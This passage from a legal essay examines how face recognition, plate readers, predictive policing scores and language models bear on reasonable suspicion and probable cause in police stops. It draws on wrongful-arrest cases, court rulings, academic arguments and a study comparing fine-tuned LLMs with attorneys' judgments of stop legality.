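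Dillon sued in June 2026. The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) said that the misidentification came from the Pinellas system, and the original defendants included the Pinellas sheriff's office. According to Biometric Update's *US police facial recognition pioneer blames user error for wrongful arrest*, that office replied that face-recognition results "are never 'matches'", that officers must always investigate independently, and that the case showed "a people problem". The amended complaint, filed in July, no longer names the Pinellas sheriff. The Jacksonville sheriff, who is still a defendant, had said publicly that he would probably kick an officer out of his office for offering a face-recognition hit as probable cause. Jacksonville Beach police said the decision to seek a warrant belonged to the prosecutors.

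Pinellas is right that O'Connell had ample reason to doubt the result. But a face search's errors are also hard for people to catch, because the software picks out the faces most like the probe image. An innocent candidate therefore usually looks like the culprit. An officer who compares the two pictures will see a resemblance, and a witness probably will too.

The line-up made this worse. Police normally fill a line-up with people who resemble their suspect, so Dillon would have been the only one of the six men chosen for looking like the man in the restaurant. The manager would probably have picked him even if he had never been to the restaurant, so her choice was not sensitive evidence in Enoch's sense. O'Connell still presented it as a second identification. Dillon's lawyers say that in more than half of the 15 known American wrongful arrests of this kind, a witness wrongly picked the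 software's candidate from a set of photographs. Nobody has counted the correct arrests, so these cases don't give an overall error rate, but they show that a line-up is a poor safeguard.

The plate search was a better check because it could have contradicted the match. It was not conclusive, since Dillon could have borrowed a car or driven on roads without readers. But O'Connell knew before he applied for the warrant that the suspect regularly ate at the restaurant and that Dillon lived 300 miles from it, which made it unlikely that they were the same man.

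### Reno and Fargo

The errors in two other cases were easier to detect. In September 2023, security staff at the Peppermill casino in Reno, Nevada, stopped Jason Killinger because face-recognition software had matched him to a man the casino had banned for falling asleep there. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* reports that Killinger was carrying several identity documents in his own name, including a Nevada driving licence with his photograph. Police officer Richard Jager called his sergeant, who told him to arrest Killinger and check his fingerprints. Jager suspected that Killinger had conspired with somebody at the state's motor vehicle department.

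Casinos can expect false alerts. If 10,000 people walk into a casino in a day and its software compares each of them with 1,000 banned customers, it makes ten million comparisons. At one false match per million, it will flag ten innocent visitors a day. Most of them can clear up the mistake by showing identification, if the officer believes it. Jager trusted the software's result over the licence, so he explained the conflict with a theory about corrupt officials. He testified in January 2026 that the arrest should never have happened because he had no corroboration. The casino has settled with Killinger, and in March a judge allowed him to add the city to his suit over its training of officers.

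Police in Fargo, North Dakota, could have looked for contradictory evidence, though they had none in front of them. They were investigating a woman who used a fake military identity card to withdraw large sums from banks, and face-recognition software linked the surveillance video to Angela Lipps, who lived in Tennessee. According to Biometric Update's *US woman jailed 5 months after facial recognition mismatch, lax police work*, the officer in charge seems to have relied on the match and a comparison of the video with her driving-licence photograph and social media accounts. Like Dillon's line-up, that comparison mostly tested for a resemblance the software had already found.

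U.S. Marshals arrested Lipps at her home in July 2025, and she stayed in jail until Christmas Eve. Her lawyer then only had to request her bank records, which showed her buying cigarettes in Tennessee at the time of the fraud. By then she could not pay her bills, and she lost her house, her car and her dog. She sued Fargo and a detective in September 2026 (Ratanpal, 2026, *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest*). In December, Electric 94.9 reported that the city had asked the court to dismiss the case (*Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit*, 2026).

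A more accurate program might have prevented all three arrests. Officers could also have prevented them with the same software by examining the evidence properly. O'Connell and Jager had the evidence and discounted it, while Fargo police did not obtain it.

### What a match can justify

All three arrests required probable cause, and judges have begun to say that a face match alone is not enough to establish it. In November 2026, S. Chad Meredith, a federal judge in Kentucky, refused to dismiss a suit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Florence had arrested for cheque fraud. Osorio accused the detective of relying solely on a face match. Prosecutors dropped the charges after Osorio showed he had not been at the bank. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), Meredith wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing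 more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI".

Meredith also refused the detective qualified immunity at this stage, though he was ruling on allegations that Osorio still has to prove. The detective denies wrongdoing.

In an Ohio murder case, the trial judge, Richard McMonagle, excluded evidence that police had found with a search warrant. Biometric Update's *Judge throws out Clearview facial recognition match in US murder case* reports that he compared a face match to a tip from an anonymous informant, which alone does not amount to probable cause. The detective had told the judge who issued the warrant only that police had "received an identification" from a fusion centre, an office that shares intelligence among agencies. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL) and others argued in a brief, summarised in NACDL's *Ohio v. Tolbert* (2026), that the detective had deliberately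 removed any mention of face recognition. The search had produced "multiple photos of multiple people", but a judge who isn't told that software made the identification can't know to ask how many candidates it returned.

None of these judges had to decide whether a match can justify a brief stop. One candidate out of eleven has a 9 per cent chance of being the culprit, which would not have satisfied most of the federal judges surveyed in 1982. But a single independent fact can change that chance a great deal. Suppose a search of a state's ten million residents produces ten wrong candidates, and the crime took place in a town of 25,000. If the wrong candidates are scattered evenly across the state, on average only 0.025 of them will live in the town. If there is a 50 per cent chance that the culprit both lives there and is found by the software, a candidate who lives there is about 95 per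 cent likely to be the culprit (0.5 divided by 0.525).

The same reasoning counted heavily against Dillon, because the manager had described a regular customer, which suggested someone local. A match can therefore add a good deal to reasonable suspicion when officers know something about the candidate that the software did not use. They also need to know that the candidate is one name from a list.

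A brief stop suits this kind of evidence in one respect, because an officer can often establish who someone is in a minute. If Jager had detained Killinger only long enough to read his licence, the mistake would have done Killinger little harm. Under *Glover*, contrary evidence can defeat an inference that was reasonable at first, so an officer who sees a valid licence in another name needs a good reason to keep holding the person.

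### Mobile Fortify

Since 2025, immigration agents have used a phone app called Mobile Fortify to identify people on the street. The app compares a photograph of a person's face with government records, reportedly some 200 million images, and returns a name and immigration details. If one comparison in a million produced a false match, a search of that size would produce about 200 wrong candidates. The Department of Homeland Security says it uses a high matching threshold, which would reduce that number.

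Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said in 2025 that Immigration and Customs Enforcement officials had described an apparent match as a "definitive" determination of a person's status. He said an agent could ignore even a birth certificate that contradicted the app. His account is secondhand, and the department maintains that it uses the app lawfully. An agent who followed such a rule would be repeating Jager's mistake as a matter of policy. He could also be wrong about the person's status after a correct match, for example if the record predates the person's naturalisation.

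An agent told a federal court in Oregon that he had photographed a woman twice with the app and that it had returned two different names. She was already in handcuffs when he took the pictures, so under *Terry* neither result could have justified detaining her. The timing will cause the same problem whenever agents hold someone still to scan her face.

In January 2026, Illinois and Chicago sued the department over its immigration operations there, including its use of Mobile Fortify. The next month, the Oregon judge, Mustafa Kasubhai, restricted warrantless immigration arrests in that state because agents were not first considering whether the person was likely to escape. His order concerned agents' power to arrest, so he did not have to decide how much weight a face match deserves as evidence.

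### One wrong digit

An officer can check a plate reader's result far more easily than a face search's, because she can read the plate herself. Late one night in March 2009, Denise Green drove her Lexus past a San Francisco police car fitted with a plate reader. The reader misread a 3 on her plate as a 7 and flagged the car as stolen. Its photograph was too blurred for the officers to check the plate, so they radioed in the reader's number. A dispatcher confirmed that the vehicle with that number was stolen, but that vehicle was a grey GMC truck.

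Sergeant Ja Han Kim heard the radio messages and pulled up behind Green at a red light. He did not read her plate because he assumed the officers with the camera had done so. Several officers pointed guns at her and made her kneel while they handcuffed her. They let her go after about twenty minutes. The dispatcher had checked the database correctly, but nobody had compared the number with the car.

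In *Green v. City and County of San Francisco* (2014), the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit revived Green's lawsuit, which the trial judge had rejected. The judges assumed that an unconfirmed reading does not by itself give police reasonable suspicion. They concluded that a jury could find Kim had acted unreasonably by stopping her without looking at the plate, and they denied him qualified immunity. This is consistent with *Hensley*, under which Kim could rely on his colleagues only if they had adequate grounds themselves.

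Police have continued to skip this check. In Española, New Mexico, in 2023 and in Toledo, Ohio, in 2024, officers stopped innocent drivers after a plate reader confused a 2 with a 7. In Aurora, Colorado, in 2020, the plate number matched, but the stolen vehicle was a motorcycle from another state. Officers made a woman's family, including children, lie face down in a car park. To avoid that mistake, officers needed to compare the state and type of vehicle as well as the number.

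Plate readers can also supply grounds for suspicion by showing where a car has been. Sanders (2026), in *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split*, reported that two federal judges disagreed that autumn about whether police need a warrant to search these records. In Oklahoma, Judge Sara Hill excluded evidence after a deputy looked up a car for no apparent reason except its California plate. The search returned a month of data, with more than fifty sightings in several states. In Alabama, Judge Bill Lewis disagreed with Hill's reasoning, finding that drivers have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their movements on public roads. If Hill is right, police may be unable to justify a stop with a travel history they obtained without a warrant, even if it is accurate.

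### When the record is wrong

Sometimes police correctly identify a person, but the record about him is false. Records can survive long after officials should have removed them. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) describes a man whom Jacksonville officers wrongly arrested in a case linked to face recognition. A judge ordered the case expunged, but a police report about it remained.

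The U.S. Supreme Court considered an arrest based on an outdated record in *Arizona v. Evans* (1995). A Phoenix officer stopped Isaac Evans for driving the wrong way down a one-way street, then arrested him because the patrol car's computer showed a warrant. Police found marijuana after the arrest. A court had cancelled the warrant 17 days earlier, but the computer still listed it, apparently because a court clerk had not reported the cancellation.

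Seven justices let the prosecution use the marijuana. Chief Justice Rehnquist reasoned that courts exclude evidence to deter police misconduct, that the officer had acted reasonably, and that excluding the marijuana would not make court clerks more careful. Justice O'Connor agreed but warned that police could not reasonably rely on a record system that had no mechanism to ensure its accuracy and routinely led to false arrests.

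In *Herring v. United States* (2009), the police had made the error. An investigator in Coffee County, Alabama, asked whether there was a warrant for Bennie Dean Herring, and a clerk in the sheriff's department of neighbouring Dale County found one in her computer. Officers arrested Herring and found methamphetamine in his pocket and a pistol in his vehicle. Within about fifteen minutes, the clerk discovered that a court had recalled the warrant five months earlier.

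The justices accepted that the arrest violated the Fourth Amendment but admitted the evidence by five votes to four. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that courts should exclude evidence only when police conduct is deliberate or culpable enough for deterrence to justify losing the evidence. He regarded this error as isolated negligence, not closely connected to the arrest. The result might differ if police had been reckless in maintaining their records, knowingly entered false information, or repeatedly made such errors. Justice Ginsburg, dissenting, thought the threat of losing evidence would encourage police to keep better records. She worried about the growing number of linked databases, through which one mistaken entry can reach officers far away.

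A prosecutor could cite both cases to defend evidence found after a misread plate or a false face match, arguing that the officer reasonably relied on the result of an isolated technical error. The defence would need evidence of a pattern, such as a log showing that a department's reader had misread hundreds of plates and that its officers had kept stopping drivers without checking the readings. Such a pattern would fit both O'Connor's warning and Roberts's exception for repeated errors.

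## Forecasts about people and reasons that can be stated

Gunshot sensors, face matching and plate readers supply facts, and an officer infers from them that somebody has committed a crime. Forecasting software makes that inference itself. It uses facts that are mostly innocent on their own, such as where a person lives, whom they know and when they travel, to calculate how likely that person is to be an offender. Police did much the same with written checklists long before they had the software, so the court rulings on those checklists are the closest precedent.

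### The drug-courier profile

American drug agents used to keep lists of traits they associated with people who carried drugs through airports. The U.S. Supreme Court considered how much weight such a profile carries in *United States v. Sokolow* (1989). *Plausible Cause* (Brennan-Marquez, 2017) lists what agents in Honolulu knew when they stopped Andrew Sokolow on his return from Miami. He had flown for more than twenty hours to make a visit of about forty-eight hours. He had checked no luggage and paid $2,100 in twenty-dollar bills. The telephone number he gave the airline did not seem to be his, which suggested a false name, and he had looked nervous. The agents found a large quantity of cocaine in his luggage.

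The appeals court had ruled the stop unlawful. Under its test, traits that couriers share with ordinary travellers counted only if agents had also seen signs of a crime in progress and the government produced figures showing that the combination did not fit significant numbers of innocent people. Chief Justice Rehnquist, writing for seven justices, rejected this test as needlessly complicated. He held that each fact was consistent with innocent travel but that together they amounted to reasonable suspicion. He wrote that an agent must state the facts behind his suspicion, and that their appearance in a profile "does not somehow detract from their evidentiary significance", but he did not say that matching a profile adds to it.

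Justice Marshall, in a dissent joined by Justice Brennan, cited earlier cases in which agents had found it suspicious that a traveller got off the plane first, last or in the middle, and that he travelled alone or with a companion. An agent can fit such a flexible profile to almost anyone. A program is better in this respect because its rule exists before the traveller lands, and a tester can count how many innocent passengers the rule would flag. The government could then produce those figures, which Rehnquist did not require.

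In *R. v. Chehil* (2013), the Supreme Court of Canada said more about what connects a profile with crime. Police looking through the passenger list for an overnight flight from Vancouver to Halifax picked out Mandeep Chehil because he was travelling alone on a one-way ticket, had paid cash shortly before departure and had checked one bag. They had a dog sniff the bag, which requires reasonable suspicion in Canada, and the dog alerted.

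Justice Karakatsanis, for a unanimous court, upheld the sniff but warned that a profile cannot replace objective facts about the individual, and that police must also weigh any facts that suggest innocence. Where logic alone does not connect the facts with crime, the prosecution must prove the connection through an officer's experience or statistics. A tested program might supply that proof, but a judge would still ask whether the facts fitted this passenger and which facts suggested innocence.

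### Michael Rich on automated suspicion

In *Machine Learning, Automated Suspicion Algorithms, and the Fourth Amendment* (2016), the law professor Michael Rich asks what happens when a program, which he calls an automated suspicion algorithm, both writes the profile and applies it. Its makers apply machine learning to government data to pick out people likely to be engaged in crime. They might give it records of past travellers, including which ones had drugs, and it derives its own rule for separating the two groups, without being told that cash tickets are suspicious. The rule may combine dozens of facts that no agent would have thought to connect.

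His argument runs as follows.

1. Someone has to establish the facts, and someone then has to decide whether those facts amount to reasonable suspicion or probable cause.
2. Tools such as radar guns help establish facts. Until now, only people have decided what the facts amount to.
3. An automated suspicion algorithm takes over that decision, because its output is a conclusion about the person.
4. The Fourth Amendment requires the decision to rest on the whole picture. A program considers only the kinds of data it learned from, while a human being can always take account of something new.
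5. The program's output therefore cannot justify a stop or search by itself.

Rich also objects to relying on averages. If police search five people who are almost certainly guilty and five who are almost certainly innocent, the average chance of guilt is about even, but that average does not justify searching the second five. Similarly, a program can have a good overall hit rate even if some of its alerts are weak, as a police force can when some of its stops are weak.

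Rich thinks the output can still count as one fact among others. Suppose the railway station also runs a program that forecasts who is carrying drugs, and it gives the man in the grey coat a score of 0.93. The officer would need to add something of her own, and she could not count his one-way ticket again if the program had already used it. She would therefore have to know what went into the score, and a judge would have to know how accurate such scores are. Rich considers existing doctrine inadequate for this and proposes measures outside the courts to ensure that these programs are accurate.

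### Lists in Chicago and Los Angeles

Police began with forecasts about places. Andrew Ferguson, a law professor at George Washington University, was among the first to ask how these forecasts would affect the law of police stops. In *Predictive Policing and Reasonable Suspicion*, Ferguson (2012) called the early results "strikingly successful" in reducing crime. He pointed out that Fourth Amendment law already involves predictions, since a search warrant is based on a prediction that police will find something in a particular place.

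Later results were mixed. In a Los Angeles trial published in 2015, researchers, including founders of the company selling the software, estimated that patrols guided by its forecasts had reduced crime by about 7 per cent. In 2023 the news outlet The Markup checked 23,631 forecasts the same company's software had made for Plainfield, New Jersey, and found that fewer than 1 in 200 matched a reported crime of the forecast type. Both findings could be true, because it may be useful to send a patrol car to a block where burglary is slightly more likely than elsewhere. But such a forecast is almost no evidence against any particular pedestrian on that block. Under *Wardlow*, a prosecutor could offer it at most as evidence about the area, and would still need something connecting the person with a crime.

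In 2013, Chicago police drew up a Strategic Subject List of 426 people whom a model rated as most at risk of involvement in a shooting, mainly because police had arrested them alongside people who were later killed. The list was partly meant to protect them, and officers visited some of them with warnings and offers of help. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, evaluated this pilot in 2016. People on the list were no less likely to be shot than similar people who were not on it, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The researchers suspected that police had been using the list to find suspects.

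A later version scored nearly 400,000 people from 0 to 500, based on factors such as how often they had been shot and their arrests for violence, weapons and drugs. Chicago's inspector general reported in January 2020 that the police had abandoned it two months earlier. He called the scores unreliable and objected that they could penalize people for arrests that had not led to a conviction.

Even an accurate score of this sort would be poor grounds for a stop, because being likely to get shot is not a crime and the forecast covers too long a period. Suppose a model correctly gives a man a 20 per cent chance of involvement in a shooting during the next eighteen months. If the risk is spread evenly, his chance of involvement on any given day is about 1 in 2,700.

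Los Angeles ranked people by points. A man received five points each for factors such as gang membership or a previous arrest with a handgun, and one point for every contact with the police. If officers stopped him because he was high on the list, they recorded the contact, and the extra point moved him further up even if he had done nothing wrong.

Arrest records can cause the same problem more slowly. If people in two districts carry drugs equally often but police send 60 per cent of patrols to the northern one, 60 per cent of drug arrests will happen there. A program that then assigns patrols in proportion to past arrests will send 60 per cent of them north again, and arrests will split the same way each year, so the error never corrects itself. If commanders instead send 80 per cent of patrols to whichever district had more arrests, the next year's records will make drug carrying look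 four times as common in the north as in the south.

This also makes arrests an unreliable test of the program. Its forecast would match the next year's arrests exactly, even though it had predicted only where the police would go. A hit rate calculated from arrests can therefore overstate the evidence against a person whom police watch closely. The problem is less serious for crimes that victims report, such as burglary, and for shootings, which police usually learn about regardless of where they patrol.

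Forecasts could also become common where the law protects people least, such as at the US border. *Reasonably Suspicious Algorithms* acknowledges that predictive policing there could make enforcement more accurate, but warns that it may dilute the reasonable suspicion standard and increase unintentional discrimination.

### Cameras and records in one room

Los Angeles stopped assigning points to people in 2019 and forecasting where crime would occur in 2020, and the European Union has since banned predictions, based only on profiling, that a person will offend. American police have built systems that gather much more information without necessarily giving anyone a score. *Video Analytics and Fourth Amendment Vision* (Ferguson, 2025) describes real-time crime centres, where officers watch feeds from cameras, plate readers, gunshot sensors and emergency calls in one room. Chicago has linked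 more than 32,000 cameras. *Nightmarish Implements* (New Rambler Review), a review of a book by the sociologist Sarah Brayne, describes Palantir software that combines arrest records and other police contacts with plate readings and outside databases.

An analyst in such a centre can search the video for every man carrying an umbrella, or trace one man's earlier movements from camera to camera. The software does this by comparing the pixels in each frame with patterns it learned from earlier images. For instance, it can pick out a dark door by its contrast with a pale wall. If it was trained on pictures of bicycles but not scooters, it may confuse the two.

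Developers have used the same method to detect behaviour, training software on videos of fights and shop robberies. Ferguson thinks this is more prone to error, because only context distinguishes an assault from a bear hug. Police can also set the system to report anything unusual, such as movement in an empty park at 2 a.m.

This last kind of alert is weaker than a courier profile. Sokolow's trip was unusual in a way that suggested a particular crime, but nobody could say what crime a nurse might be committing by walking her dog after a late shift, even if it is unusual. The alert would be a good reason to send a patrol car past the park, but not to detain her.

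Ferguson mainly argues that using video analytics in this way is itself a Fourth Amendment search. Courts have traditionally held that people can expect little privacy in public. He thinks that rule fits an officer watching a screen but not software that identifies every object in view and makes each one traceable across a city. He also relies on the U.S. Supreme Court's recent concern about long-term digital tracking. If he is right, a judge might suppress the results of analytics used without a warrant, even if they were accurate. *Chatrie*, decided after he wrote, supports his argument somewhat, but it concerned location records held by Google rather than images from cameras on public streets.

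These systems, and the AI models that can now work with them, undermine the fourth step in Rich's argument. The programs he had in mind took a fixed set of inputs, so they could not consider the reason for a journey unless someone had included it. Current models can read video, text and records together, and nobody has to decide in advance which details might matter. If the man in the grey coat had emailed the station that morning to say he was an actor and would be carrying a prop gun, a model with access to the email could take that into account, even if its makers had never thought about prop guns.

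Such a model still cannot use what no device has recorded, like a smell or what the man would say if someone spoke to him. But officers also act on incomplete information. In *R.W.*, Vanterpool did not know why anyone had called the vehicle suspicious. The totality rule requires police and judges to weigh together the facts they have, and Karakatsanis wrote in *Chehil* that police need not go looking for innocent explanations. A model that weighs all the information the police hold might satisfy the rule better than a busy officer.

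A model that can respond to any detail overcomes Rich's objection, but its accuracy is harder to establish, which is now a better reason for Rich's conclusion. If a program weighs the same thirty facts about everyone, testers can run it on thousands of past cases and measure how often it is right. The more flexible model will keep receiving combinations of details it has never been tested on, so its average record may not apply to the case in front of the judge.

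### When police already know the man

Ferguson thinks the more immediate change is in what officers know about the people they see. In a typical *Terry* case, the officer watches a stranger. Ferguson calls this "small data" suspicion in *Big Data and Predictive Reasonable Suspicion* (2015). He then imagines police investigating a series of robberies. Face recognition identifies a known robber walking through the neighbourhood, doing nothing overtly criminal. The patrol car's screen shows his arrests, convictions and criminal associates, and where he has been for the past six hours. Licence-plate records connect him with visits to pawn shops soon after earlier robberies.

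All of this information is about one particular man, so it seems to meet the usual demand for individualized suspicion. It also changes how an officer interprets his behaviour. McFadden grew suspicious after two strangers walked past the same store window about a dozen times. An officer who knows a man has robbed shops may become suspicious when that man looks in once. Ferguson fears that reasonable suspicion could become practically irrelevant as a protection, because police with enough data will nearly always have something specific to cite.

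His example combines evidence of two different things. The visits to pawn shops suggest that the man committed the earlier robberies, and *Hensley* allows police to stop someone to investigate a past felony. If the timing is close enough, the stop would be an ordinary one, based on good evidence that happened to come from a database. The man's convictions and his presence in the neighbourhood are only weak evidence that he may be about to commit another robbery. Even if he robs someone there once a month and walks through every day, the chance that he will rob someone on a given walk is about 3 per cent. If he has given up crime, the system will still flag him every day.

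Ferguson would use the same kind of data to strengthen the standard, for example by requiring officers to check for information in a suspect's favour before they stop him. A location record that places a man near one of five robberies may also show that he was across town during the other four.

### A reason a judge can assess

It is still an open question whether a sufficiently accurate forecast needs reasons at all. Brennan-Marquez, one of the two law professors who proposed a cap on stops, imagines a "Contraband Detector" that finds homes likely to contain illegal weapons. It uses more than a hundred inputs and is right 80 per cent of the time, but it displays only an address. Police ask a judge for a warrant to search an apartment it has flagged, and their only evidence is the tool's track record. Brennan-Marquez thinks the judge should refuse, as Berman would in her car example.

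He argues that probable cause and reasonable suspicion both require a plausible explanation, which is different from a high probability. The police must say why the facts point to crime. The judge must be able to follow their reasoning, compare it with the best innocent explanation and check that it is consistent with the rest of the law.

Brennan-Marquez illustrates the difference with a healthy eighteen-year-old who has heart palpitations and unusually long limbs. Marfan syndrome would explain both, so the teenager has good reason to call a doctor, though the condition affects only two or three people in 10,000 and he probably doesn't have it. Conversely, Brennan-Marquez would not let police search a home solely because it uses ten times the normal amount of electricity, even if 80 per cent of such homes have turned out to contain drug laboratories. The occupant might be running a computer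 server or cooking a great deal, and the police know nothing that would help a judge compare those possibilities with a laboratory.

He reads *Sokolow* the same way. The majority asked what would explain such a trip and found drug trafficking a plausible answer, without estimating how many people with Sokolow's itinerary carry drugs. When Justice Stevens asked about someone who made the same journey on Super Bowl weekend, the government's lawyer agreed that an obvious explanation could make a difference. This reading fits the opinion well, but a judge estimating probabilities without numbers could reason the same way. A Super Bowl in Miami would make an innocent trip more likely as well as easier to explain.

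The electricity example is harder to accept. If 80 per cent of such homes contain laboratories, the other 20 per cent already include all the keen cooks and computer enthusiasts. Selbst's *A Mild Defense of Our New Machine Overlords* (2017) similarly objects that a program with enough data about each home would already have taken account of facts that distinguish servers from laboratories, so it could weigh innocent explanations without stating them.

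Brennan-Marquez wants explanations for reasons other than accuracy. A program might rely on race, religion or membership of a political group, and a judge who sees only an address cannot object. People also need some idea of what conduct will bring the police to their door. And officers who know they will have to explain themselves may be more careful beforehand. He concedes that most decisions about suspicion raise no such problem, and that a machine could in theory make those, but he argues that nobody can tell in advance which decisions will. An outside auditor might still detect reliance on race better than a judge could, because the auditor would examine thousands of outputs and the judge sees only one defendant.

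### Dogs and furtive movements

Drug dogs are a problem for anyone who demands explanations, because a dog cannot explain its alert, yet under *Harris* an alert from a properly trained dog can justify a search. Brennan-Marquez answers that the handler sees the alert happen and can judge whether something went wrong. Judges have doubted alerts given in sweltering heat, for example, or to cash that may not have smelled of drugs. He says officers cannot judge the Contraband Detector this way because it makes its predictions out of context.

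Selbst points out that this contradicts the hundred inputs, which are presumably facts about the address and its surroundings. If the model depends on whether the address is a house or a flat, its estimate will change when somebody enters that fact. Brennan-Marquez would do better to rely on Enoch's sensitivity test, which he says largely overlaps with his own. Unlike a forecast from a tenant's record, a dog's alert can pass that test, so an officer has less need for an explanation of the alert.

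Critics also object that officers make up their reasons. Bambauer writes that signs such as nervousness "can be imagined or, worse still, manufactured through deceit". In *Floyd*, one New York officer testified that "furtive movements" could include changing direction, "walking in a certain way" or stuttering. Another said the phrase usually meant someone hanging around in front of a building or sitting on the benches. Many of the forms officers filled in did not name a suspected crime.

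Brennan-Marquez replies that accuracy figures can expose empty explanations. Only 6 per cent of the New York stops led to an arrest, which made the reasons on the forms hard to believe. This is a good answer, but it makes the explanations depend on the statistics. A judge who heard only one officer describe one man's furtive movements could easily have believed the officer.

An auditor can also test a program by changing a person's race or postcode in its data, running it again and comparing the scores. An officer's decision cannot be tested this way, because nobody can replay McFadden's afternoon with men of another race on the corner and see whether he still follows them.

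### Explanations produced afterwards

That kind of test is also the basis of many explanations for a program's output. Selbst notes that an engineer who cannot follow a model's calculations can still vary the inputs and see how the output changes. The engineer might find that the man in the grey coat would have scored 0.40 instead of 0.93 if he had bought a return ticket with a bank card. Selbst thinks the important question is what kind of explanation the law requires. Developers commonly set aside about a tenth of their data to test whether a model works, but he agrees that "the data says so" is not a satisfactory answer.

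Whether an explanation of this kind is enough depends on what the judge needs it for. Sometimes the facts it identifies will justify the stop by themselves. If the program flagged a traveller with Sokolow's itinerary, cash and apparent false name, a judge could uphold the stop on those facts under *Sokolow*. The program would only have drawn attention to the traveller, as McFadden's first glance did with his suspects. The facts need not have produced the score, provided the police had them before the stop. Brennan-Marquez accepts that police may rely on a convincing explanation they could have given, and the officer's actual thinking is likewise irrelevant under *Whren*.

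An accurate explanation of the score matters when the other facts are too weak to justify the stop. A one-way ticket bought with cash is not enough to detain someone at a railway station. If the prosecutor says this combination is significant because of the program's score, the judge is relying on the program's calculation, so the explanation has to describe that calculation accurately. A list of the three most important inputs may leave out most of what produced the score. The judge would also need test results showing that the combination is associated with crime.

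An explanation's accuracy matters just as much when a defendant suspects discrimination. One that mentions the ticket but omits his postcode could hide what he wants to challenge. Language models make this problem worse because they can write a plausible justification for almost any score, whatever produced it. A police force that attached such text to its alerts would be automating stock justifications like "furtive movements".

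The explanation should also exist before the stop. Under *Terry*, courts judge a stop by the facts available when the seizure begins, and the company may have updated its software by the time of a hearing. A police force would need to keep the inputs, the program version and the explanation as they were when the alert went out. It should also show the explanation to the officer. She can't tell what would count against a bare score of 0.93, but if her phone lists the cash and the one-way ticket, she can notice that the man is carrying a removal firm's invoice and a box of kitchen pans, and leave him alone.

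## Language models that judge whether a stop was lawful

Even if the officer's phone lists the cash and the one-way ticket, somebody has to decide whether those facts amount to reasonable suspicion. Michael Rich thought a program could not make that decision. But a large language model, which is trained on a great deal of text, can generate an answer to the legal question directly from an officer's description of a stop. Researchers have compared such answers with lawyers' answers.

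### 41,332 stops in one city

Abrams and Choi's *Prose and Cons* uses police records from an unnamed large American city. After a lawsuit over its stops, the city agreed to let lawyers check a random sample of them. Officers write a short account of why they stopped each person. The plaintiffs' attorneys read 41,332 of these accounts, from 2014 to 2024, and marked each stop as having or lacking reasonable suspicion. (A later draft dates the stops from 2012 to 2023.) They were supposed to consider only what the officer knew before the stop, so a gun found afterward could not justify it.

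The later draft of Abrams and Choi quotes some of the accounts. In one, police saw a man "acting suspiciously" in front of a high school, which the attorneys thought was inadequate grounds for a stop. In another, a man matched a verified description of someone breaking into a building. He turned out to be a contractor working there, but the attorneys still accepted the stop because reasonable suspicion can be mistaken.

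Abrams and Choi fine-tuned Llama 3, a model from Meta, which means they adjusted it by training it on examples of the task. They used 55 per cent of the accounts for this and 15 per cent to choose settings, and tested the model on the rest. They also tried a simpler statistical method based on word counts, OpenAI's o3 with detailed written instructions but no fine-tuning, and a law student whom they had trained. Accuracy here means agreement with the plaintiffs' attorneys:

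| | Stops | Frisks |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Llama 3 | 87.9% | 76.9% |
| Logistic regression on word counts | 83.4% | 74.7% |
| o3 with instructions | 81.5% | 64.1% |
| Calling everything lawful | 80.3% | 73.6% |
| Law student | 77.0% | 52.0% |

Llama 3 also gives a probability that each stop was lawful. It agreed with the attorneys 98.2 per cent of the time on the half of stops where that probability was furthest from 50 per cent. It could classify 74.6 per cent of stops with 95 per cent accuracy, but only 29.6 per cent of frisks. A frisk requires reason to think the person is armed and dangerous, and the researchers had only 7,795 examples. In the later draft, a fine-tuned version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reached 90.1 per cent on stops and 80.8 per cent on frisks.

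### How many unlawful stops the model finds

The fourth row of the table shows the result of approving every stop without using a model. The attorneys approved 80.3 per cent of the stops, so this approach would agree with them 80.3 per cent of the time but never find an unlawful stop. For frisks, Llama 3 did only about three percentage points better than approving every frisk.

Abrams and Choi do not report what share of the unlawful stops Llama 3 identified at its ordinary cut-off, but it can be estimated from the accuracy and F1 they do report. F1 combines the share of lawful stops the model labelled correctly with the share of its "lawful" labels that were correct. In 1,000 typical stops, 197 would be unlawful. The two scores imply that Llama 3 would correctly label about 111 of these, or 56 per cent, and label the other 86 lawful. It would also label about 35 lawful stops unlawful. About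 one in ten of the stops it labelled lawful would therefore be unlawful. By the same calculation, GPT-4.1 identified about 70 per cent of the unlawful stops.

The law student looks better on this measure, having caught about 52 per cent of the unlawful stops, almost as many as Llama 3. He scored below the rubber stamp because he also judged about 136 lawful stops in every 1,000 to be unlawful.

The 98.2 per cent figure also warrants caution. Most stops in the sample were lawful and many were easy to judge, so the half on which the model was most confident probably consists largely of stops that nobody would have challenged.

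### One side's lawyers and the officer's story

Llama 3 learned the views of one side's lawyers in a lawsuit. The city's attorney also reviewed 1,311 of the stops and agreed with those lawyers on 1,140, or 87.0 per cent. Abrams and Choi suggest that 87.9 per cent accuracy may be near the limit for a model, because beyond that point the experts disagree.

That is plausible, but it does not mean the model understands the law better than the city's attorney does. The model had been trained on more than 22,000 of the plaintiffs' attorneys' decisions, and the city's attorney was working for the other side. Agreement of 87 per cent is also less impressive than it sounds, because two people who each approved 80 per cent of stops at random would agree 68 per cent of the time. The later draft offers some evidence that the disagreements were over hard cases. The two sides agreed on 95.6 per cent of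 stops in the eighth of cases where GPT-4.1 was most confident, but on only 65.4 per cent in the eighth where it was least confident.

Some of what the models learned was local. The instructions for o3 listed grounds that the city's settlement treats as never enough alone to justify a stop, such as loitering and "furtive movements". They also required o3 to accept stops made moments after gunshots, although the judges in *Foster* disagreed on much the same question. A police force elsewhere could not simply adopt the model, because courts there might disagree with these rules.

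One instruction to Llama 3 listed the suspect's possession of contraband as a ground for suspicion, without adding that the officer had to know about it before the stop. That seems wrong in any jurisdiction. Since the accounts can mention what police found, the model may have approved some stops for a reason the attorneys were told to ignore.

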